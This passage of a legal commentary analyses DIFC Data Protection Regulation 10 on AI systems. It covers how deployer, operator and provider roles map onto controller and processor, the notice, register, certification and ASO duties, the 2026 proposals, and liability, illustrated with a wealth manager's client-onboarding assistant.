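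The final EU AI Act avoids most of this difficulty. It defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The fund in the example does not use the consultancy's agent, so it would not be a deployer in the EU. The EU also keeps this role separate from data protection law, so a deployer is a controller under the GDPR only if it determines the purposes and means of processing.

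The main argument for DIFC's breadth is that somebody should always be accountable, even when nobody chose the purpose of the Processing. People who suffer harm may also find it easier to pursue a business they have dealt with than a distant developer. In its note to the design principles, DIFC calls Deployers and Operators "the visible entities" and expects them to demand contractual assurances from developers.

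However, broad definitions can impose duties on people who cannot carry them out. The fund cannot see the agent's instructions or correct its mistakes, and the consultancy may refuse to change the instructions or fix the mistakes. Making more parties responsible could also lead each to assume that another is doing the work.

The case for reading "Deployer" broadly is strong for a company that puts a System to work but much weaker for a person who only receives its output. Almost every System operates under someone's authority or direction, and that person is already a Deployer, so counting every recipient as one too would rarely fill a gap in accountability.

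### The power to extend the Law's definitions

The Ruler enacted the definition of Controller as part of the Law, but the board of the DIFC Authority made Regulation 10. Under English common law principles, a body normally cannot use power delegated by a statute to rewrite that statute, unless the statute clearly allows it. A Deployer that never determined a purpose could therefore argue that the board had no power to treat it as a Controller.

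The board's best answer is Article 53 of the Law, which allows it to make Regulations on "any matters related to the application of the Law". The Commissioner may also propose Regulations that further the Law's purposes, which under Article 5 include protecting Data Subjects' rights in relation to emerging technologies. Schedule 1 also helps, because it provides that a reference to the Law includes the Regulations and that the defined terms apply "unless the context indicates otherwise", which leaves some room for a different meaning.

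A challenger could reply that the examples in Article 53 are mostly administrative: complaints, appeals, fines, fees, forms and record-keeping. Article 65 expressly allows the board to exempt Controllers from the Law, but no article expressly allows it to create new ones. Because Article 61 refers to contraventions by a Controller or Processor, the Commissioner would have to prove that a Deployer met the ordinary definition if there were no deeming provision.

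The new roles may also be open to a procedural objection. Article 53 normally requires the Commissioner to publish draft Regulations and the DIFC Authority to allow at least 30 days for comments. The April 2023 draft did not contain the new roles, so unless DIFC published a later draft, the public had no chance to comment on them. However, consultation would be pointless if a draft could never change afterwards, and the Commissioner can skip these steps where delay would harm the DIFC or a Data Subject.

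The deeming provision is probably valid, because Article 53 is broad and Regulation 10 addresses a real difficulty in applying the Law to new technology. The case for its validity is strongest when it applies to a company that sets an agent to work. A court would have more reason to doubt its application to someone who only receives a report, because that person is very unlike a Controller as Schedule 1 describes one.

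### Beneficiaries outside the DIFC

Treating a foreign company as a Controller merely because it benefits from a System leads to a circular argument. The Regulations apply only to people to whom the Law applies, and the Law applies to Controllers and Processors with the required connection to the DIFC. But the company may be a Controller only because Regulation 10 treats it as one.

Suppose a Singapore fund contracts with a DIFC manager to receive monthly summaries of investors' circumstances, which the manager's agent writes in the DIFC. On a broad reading, the deeming provision applies "for the purposes of" the whole Law, including Article 6, which sets the Law's scope. The fund would then be a Controller for Processing in the DIFC, and the contract could be the necessary stable arrangement. On a narrow reading, Regulation 10 can apply to the fund only if the fund already comes within Article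 6.

The narrow reading is better. The deeming provision gives a Deployer a role but does not specify where the Deployer acts. Since the 2025 amendment did not extend the Law to foreign businesses that target people in the DIFC, it would be surprising if a foreign company came under the Law for doing even less. But the fund should not rely too heavily on the narrow reading, because the Commissioner could adopt the broad one.

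The problem is more immediate for companies incorporated in the DIFC, because the Law covers their Processing anywhere in the world. If a DIFC subsidiary regularly receives AI-written credit summaries from its London parent, the deeming provision could make the subsidiary a Controller for the parent's Processing in London.

### A client-onboarding assistant

A DIFC wealth manager uses a language-model assistant to interview new clients and rate how much investment risk each can bear. A vendor built the assistant to sell to wealth managers and runs it on this manager's instructions. The assistant relies on another company's model, so the vendor sends clients' answers to that company's servers. A DIFC broker regularly receives the ratings and uses them to decide which trades to accept.

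The wealth manager is a Deployer under every alternative in the definition. It would be a Controller even without Regulation 10, because it decided why and how to assess its clients. The vendor is a Provider because it developed the assistant for others, and an Operator because it runs the assistant for the manager and at the manager's direction. The law therefore treats the vendor as a Processor.

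The model company developed its model to make it available to businesses such as the vendor, so it is a Provider of the model if the model is itself a System. It also runs the model on the vendor's instructions. It is probably an Operator, because the vendor passes on the manager's direction and the deeming provision allows for Sub-processors. If a court rejected that reading, the company would still be an ordinary Sub-processor, because the vendor engaged it to Process client data.

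The broker is the hardest party to classify. It has no authority over the assistant and gives it no directions, but it receives the benefit of the output. The literal wording makes it a Deployer and perhaps a Joint Controller with the manager. If the broker knows where the ratings come from, it has little room to argue for a narrower reading, because it arranged to receive them regularly. If it had also helped design the rating criteria, it could be a Joint Controller under the ordinary test.

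Now suppose the manager runs the assistant on its own servers, which send clients' answers directly to the model company. The vendor delivers the software and does nothing more.

| Party | Vendor runs the assistant | Manager runs the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth manager | Deployer; Controller | Deployer; Controller |
| Vendor | Provider and Operator; Processor | Provider only |
| Model company | Provider and probably Operator; Sub-processor | Provider and probably Operator; Processor |
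| Broker | Deployer on the literal wording; Controller, perhaps jointly | No change |

The manager does not become an Operator by running the assistant, because it is not a Provider and is not acting for another Deployer. The vendor is no longer an Operator, although it would still be one under Waystone's description. If the vendor's engineers later log in to fix a fault and see client records, the vendor would probably be an ordinary Processor for that work. If they monitor the assistant continuously on the manager's instructions, the vendor is probably supervising it and becomes an Operator again.

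## Dividing the duties between deployer and operator

Regulation 10 places no duty on the Deployer alone or on the Operator alone. Some of its rules bind "a Deployer or an Operator", and others bind anyone who deals with a System commercially. The division of duties comes instead from the Law's separate rules for Controllers and Processors, and from contracts.

### Principles for both roles

When Personal Data is Processed for use in a System or to help a System learn, Regulation 10.2.1 requires the Deployer or Operator to follow Article 9 of the Law, which contains the general principles of data protection. Processing needs a lawful basis and must be fair and transparent. The data must be accurate, secure and limited to what is necessary. Although the wording is "a Deployer or an Operator", DIFC confirms in its guidance note that both must comply.

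Article 9 also limits what an AI agent may do with data. A business must determine its purposes for the data when it collects it, and later Processing must not be incompatible with those purposes. A System that defines a new purpose within human-set limits can therefore satisfy Regulation 10.3.2(a) and still breach Article 9. For example, an agent might search a client's payslips for signs of a divorce when the client provided them to open an account and was not told they might be used this way.

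### The notice to users

Regulation 10.2.2 applies when someone uses an application or website service that employs a System to Process Personal Data. A Deployer or an Operator must give users a clear notice when they first use the System. The notice has to describe:

- any technology in the System that may Process Personal Data without a human initiating, controlling or directing it;
- the effect of the System on people's ability to exercise their rights;
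- the human-defined purposes of the Processing;
- the human-defined principles and limits within which the System can define further purposes;
- the output, and how it is used;
- the principles behind the System's design, including any built-in safeguards;
- the codes, certifications or principles the developers followed, such as those of the OECD or of NIST, the US standards agency.

The item on rights matters when a vendor trains a model on clients' answers, because the vendor may be unable to remove one client's data later. The notice should warn clients of that before they type anything.

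DIFC wants the notice to contain enough detail for people to assess the risks and decide whether to object. But the duty is to alert users, and the people whose data is processed are often not users. For example, a client's spouse may appear throughout the client's file but never use the application, and so has to rely on the Law's ordinary rules about informing Data Subjects.

### Evidence and the register

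A Deployer or an Operator must also be able to produce evidence on request. Part of this is proof that the System meets any certification requirements. The rest concerns algorithms that make the System seek human intervention in three situations:

- the Processing may have an unfair or discriminatory impact on a Data Subject;
- a government authority must have access to Personal Data to prevent or prosecute crime;
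- the Processing may breach Regulation 9, which covers digital marketing, cookies and consent.

Each situation also requires a risk and impact assessment.

These are design requirements in practice, since an algorithm must exist before anyone can produce evidence of it. The first is the hardest to meet, because a language model that treats some applicants unfairly usually gives no sign of it and cannot reliably judge its own fairness. It is more practical for software outside the model to send certain cases to a person, such as every rating that would bar a client from a product. The Regulations do not define "algorithm", so a simple rule of this kind should count.

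"Any affected party" can ask for the evidence about certification and discrimination, and "any relevant party" can ask for the rest of the evidence. The Regulations define neither phrase. A rejected loan applicant is clearly affected, but a competitor who is just curious is presumably neither affected nor relevant. The Deployer or Operator may redact or summarise the evidence only as far as necessary to protect its intellectual property or comply with other laws, and the Commissioner can demand the full version.

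The register records the System's use cases, why the Processing is necessary and proportionate, and how Data Subjects can access their information. It also states whether the System will be used solely for automated decisions, and who else receives data, on what lawful basis and in which countries. The right to redact does not apply to the register. The Law's general record-keeping duty exempts businesses with fewer than 50 employees unless they engage in high-risk Processing, but Regulation 10 has no such exemption for the register.

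### What "a Deployer or an Operator" means

Regulation 10.2.2 is best read to mean that either party may perform these duties, and that both are in breach if neither does. The redaction rule supports the first half of this reading, because it makes whichever party redacts a document responsible for giving the Commissioner the original. The second half is an inference, based on the fact that the duties would have no force if each party could excuse itself by pointing to the other.

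The Commissioner would probably turn to the Deployer first. The Law already requires Controllers to inform Data Subjects, and DIFC said it aimed to make the Deployer "generally accountable". But the Deployer often lacks the necessary information. For example, a bank knows why it uses a credit model and how it uses the scores, but perhaps only the vendor knows which safeguards the model has.

### Design concepts and the bans on commercial use

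Regulation 10.3.1 sets out five design concepts for Systems in products or services that may affect a Data Subject:

| Concept | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Ethical | Algorithmic decisions, and the history of the data behind them, should be unbiased |
| Fairness | Equal treatment regardless of race, gender and similar factors, with bias avoided or, where possible, mitigated |
| Transparent | Processing that Data Subjects can understand in non-technical terms, with supporting evidence |
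| Secure | Confidential data, and no breaches that could cause financial, psychological or other harm |
| Accountability | Mechanisms to ensure responsibility for the System and its outcomes, such as regular audits |

The word "should" appears in the first two concepts and "must" in the other three. A court might therefore be more forgiving of a model with some remaining bias than of one whose decisions nobody can explain.

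Regulation 10.3.1 does not specify who must follow these concepts. Under Regulation 10.3.2(b), no person may use, operate, provide or offer a System commercially to Process Personal Data unless its design complies with the concepts and it meets any applicable certification requirements. This ban also covers a Provider that only sells software.

But the ban may be hard to enforce against such a Provider. The Regulations' procedure for fines refers only to Controllers and Processors, and a company that never handles the buyer's data is neither for the Processing of that data. The Commissioner could argue that any vendor with employees is a Controller of their records and so is subject to the Law, but that would be a weak basis for fining the vendor for a defect in its product.

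### How contracts fill the gaps

Article 24 of the Law requires a written contract between a Controller and a Processor, and therefore between a Deployer and its Operator. Among other things, the Processor must act on the Controller's documented instructions. The Commissioner's office has published suggested clauses, according to DIFC's *Data Export & Sharing*, though the parties may write their own if they cover the required content. These clauses are separate from DIFC's standard clauses for exporting data, so a DIFC firm whose vendor hosts client records in a country without adequate protection may need both.

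Article 24 predates Regulation 10, so meeting its requirements alone will not determine who writes the notice or keeps the register. The contract should therefore assign both duties. It should also require the vendor to supply the evidence about human intervention, maintain any certification, and give warning before changing the model, because a new model could make the notice inaccurate.

A Provider that only delivers software is not a Processor, so Article 24 does not apply to the sale. The buyer then depends on warranties in the purchase agreement that the System follows the five design concepts, and DIFC expects buyers to demand this kind of assurance. A small firm may struggle to get such a warranty from a large model company. A good warranty may let a Deployer recover the money for a fine from its vendor, but the Deployer can't ask the Commissioner to fine the vendor instead.

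### High-risk Systems

Regulation 10.3.3 adds a stricter ban for certain high-risk Processing. No person may use or provide a System commercially for it unless:

1. the Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for such Systems;
2. the System complies with all of them;
3. the System Processes Personal Data solely for human-defined or human-approved purposes;
4. the Deployer or Operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO).

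All four conditions apply, because the official text joins them with "and". Mayer Brown joins them with "or", which would let a firm satisfy the rule merely by appointing an officer.

The third condition rules out purposes that a System defines for itself, even within limits set by humans. An agent that may normally choose its own purposes within those limits must stop and get a person's approval when its work is high-risk.

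The ASO must have much the same competencies, status and tasks as a data protection officer (DPO), the person who independently oversees an organisation's compliance with the Law. It appears to be enough for either the Deployer or the Operator to appoint one. The Deployer is usually the better choice if the vendor is abroad. DIFC says in its FAQs that businesses outside the zone do not ordinarily have to appoint even a DPO.

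Schedule 1 of the Law lists four kinds of High Risk Processing Activities, and Regulation 10.3.3 cites only limb (a). Limb (a) covers adopting new or different technologies or methods that materially increase the risk to Data Subjects' security or rights, or make those rights harder to exercise. The other limbs cover risky Processing of a considerable amount of data, systematic evaluation of people that leads to serious decisions, and Processing of a material amount of sensitive data such as health records.

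Because Regulation 10.3.3 relies on limb (a), the new-technology limb, a hospital group's diagnostic model could, oddly, Process thousands of medical files without a certificate if the technology was no longer new or did not materially increase the risk. The hospital would still need an impact assessment, because the Law's general high-risk duties cover all four limbs. DIFC's note refers to "any" High Risk Processing Activities, which suggests DIFC may have wanted a wider ban, but the binding text is narrower. Clyde & Co also explain the ban through limb (a).

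The words "new or different" probably mean new or different compared with what the business used before. A bank that replaces human interviewers with a chatbot adopts a different method, even if chatbots are common elsewhere.

### Certification and the January 2026 date

When Regulation 10 took effect in September 2023, no certification scheme existed. DIFC stated in its note that no System could be used for high-risk Processing until the Commissioner had issued requirements, so all such use was at first banned. The scheme was still in preparation in July 2024. According to the Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024), an award entry by DIFC, an advisory committee was working on certification and on a "job description" for the ASO.

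Waystone reports that DIFC has since published a framework. GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation 10*, a machine-written summary of it, describes criteria for accrediting certification bodies, which must be independent and expert, and for auditing high-risk Systems. By November 2025, DIFC had approved only one external body to issue certificates, the privacy consultancy White Label Consultancy, according to Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025). GCC LexAI reports that DIFC also runs a Regulation 10 Accelerator, a testing route for which applicants supply a design document and a demonstration of their System.

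The first condition of Regulation 10.3.3 therefore appears to be met, so a high-risk System can now be lawful if it obtains a certificate and meets the other conditions. In January 2026, Mayer Brown still expected more guidance on high-risk Systems, so further rules may follow. DIFC also plans general certification requirements for all Systems, but according to GCC LexAI's summary, the framework concerns high-risk ones.

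It is less clear whether enforcement began in January 2026. The website Noqta reports a compliance deadline of 1 January 2026 and says enforcement has begun. In November 2025, Pinsent Masons referred to approaching "key Regulation 10 compliance deadlines", which fits that account but gives no date. Neither the Regulations nor DIFC's FAQs mention a January 2026 deadline. The Commissioner may have chosen that date to start checking compliance or asking for certificates. Either way, the duties have been binding since 1 September 2023, so breaches before January 2026 may not be exempt.

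### The 2026 proposals

DIFC's Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026 proposes changing several of these duties. As of early December, there were no reports that the proposals had become law, so the 2023 text still appears to apply.

According to Hadef & Partners, the proposed sixth design concept, safety, would require safeguards to identify how a System uses data and to assess risks of harm, including physical harm. The proposal would also add the word "physical" to the security concept, in line with the planned guidance on notices for devices. If no suitable code or certification exists for a type of System, the notice would instead have to describe the privacy measures built into the System. The Commissioner could then request an impact assessment or convene a body to review the System.

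The ASO would need regulatory, technical and organisational expertise beyond that of a DPO, so being a DPO would not by itself qualify someone for the role. A business that needs no ASO would still have to make someone within the business responsible for compliance. Under a new Regulation 11, the Commissioner could recognise outside certification schemes, so a vendor with an equivalent foreign certificate might not have to get certified again in the DIFC.

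Jacques Visser told Gulf News, in *DIFC gives firms 30 days to respond to new AI data rules* (2026), that the amendments were meant to provide clarity. However, they leave the division of duties between deployer and operator unchanged, so they would not clarify it.

### Who pays for a breach

The Commissioner can impose fines up to the maximums in Schedule 2 of the Law for particular breaches, such as starting high-risk Processing without an impact assessment. For other breaches, the Commissioner can impose a general fine under Article 62(3). General fines have no statutory maximum and are meant for exceptional cases, according to Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties*, written before the 2025 amendment. The firm also expects the Commissioner to be more lenient towards businesses that have tried to comply.

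The Commissioner's office starts at least 100 inspections a year through an automated questionnaire, so it can discover a breach without receiving a complaint. Misleading notices and false claims of certification carry an extra risk because the Regulations list both as examples of unfair or deceptive practices and mention Regulation 10 specifically.

Compensation is separate from fines and depends much more on a party's role. As DIFC explains in its FAQs, Article 64 makes any Controller involved in unlawful Processing liable for the damage it causes. A Processor is liable only if it breached obligations specifically directed to Processors or departed from the Controller's lawful instructions. Because the deeming provision applies across the whole Law, a Deployer faces the wider liability even if it never chose the purpose. Regulation 10.2.2 names Operators, so a court could well treat its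 duties as directed to Processors and hold an Operator liable for breaching them.

Data Subjects can complain to the Commissioner about the outcome of a System's Processing, and under the 2025 amendment they can also sue directly in the DIFC Courts. They would still have to show that the breach harmed them, which is easier for someone denied a loan because of a biased model than for someone who never saw a notice.

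### Duties for the onboarding assistant

In the earlier onboarding example, a vendor runs a wealth manager's assistant on another company's model, and a broker receives the risk ratings. The assistant is probably high-risk under limb (a), because it replaces a human interview and sends financial details to another company. The wealth manager should plan as if it is.

| Duty | Whom the rule binds | Sensible division |
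|---|---|---|
| Article 9 principles | Deployer and Operator | Each party, for its own part in the Processing |
| Notice | Deployer or Operator | Vendor shows it on the first screen; manager approves the wording |
| Evidence of human intervention | Deployer or Operator | Vendor and model company supply it; manager answers requests |
| Register | Deployer or Operator | Manager keeps it; vendor supplies details of the model company |
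| Article 24 contracts | Controller and Processor | Manager with vendor; vendor with model company |
| Five design concepts | Any person, through the ban on commercial use | Vendor and model company give warranties; manager checks them |
| High-risk certification | Any person | Vendor obtains it before launch |
| ASO | Deployer or Operator | Manager appoints one |

The broker is a Deployer under the literal wording of Regulation 10, but it has no screen where it can show clients a notice. The manager's notice should therefore say that the broker receives the ratings and uses them to decide which trades to accept.

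If the assistant goes live and nobody shows the notice, the manager and the vendor are probably both in breach, whatever their contract provides. Regulation 10 sets no fine for this. The March 2022 version of Schedule 2 predates the regulation, and none of the 2025 changes reported by law firms adds one. The penalty for breaching Regulation 10.2.2 itself is therefore the general fine, which has no upper limit. If the manager also failed to give clients the information required by Article 29 of the Law, the Commissioner could instead impose any fine listed for that breach. For a single omission that the vendor corrects promptly, a direction to fix it or a modest fine seems more likely than a large fine.
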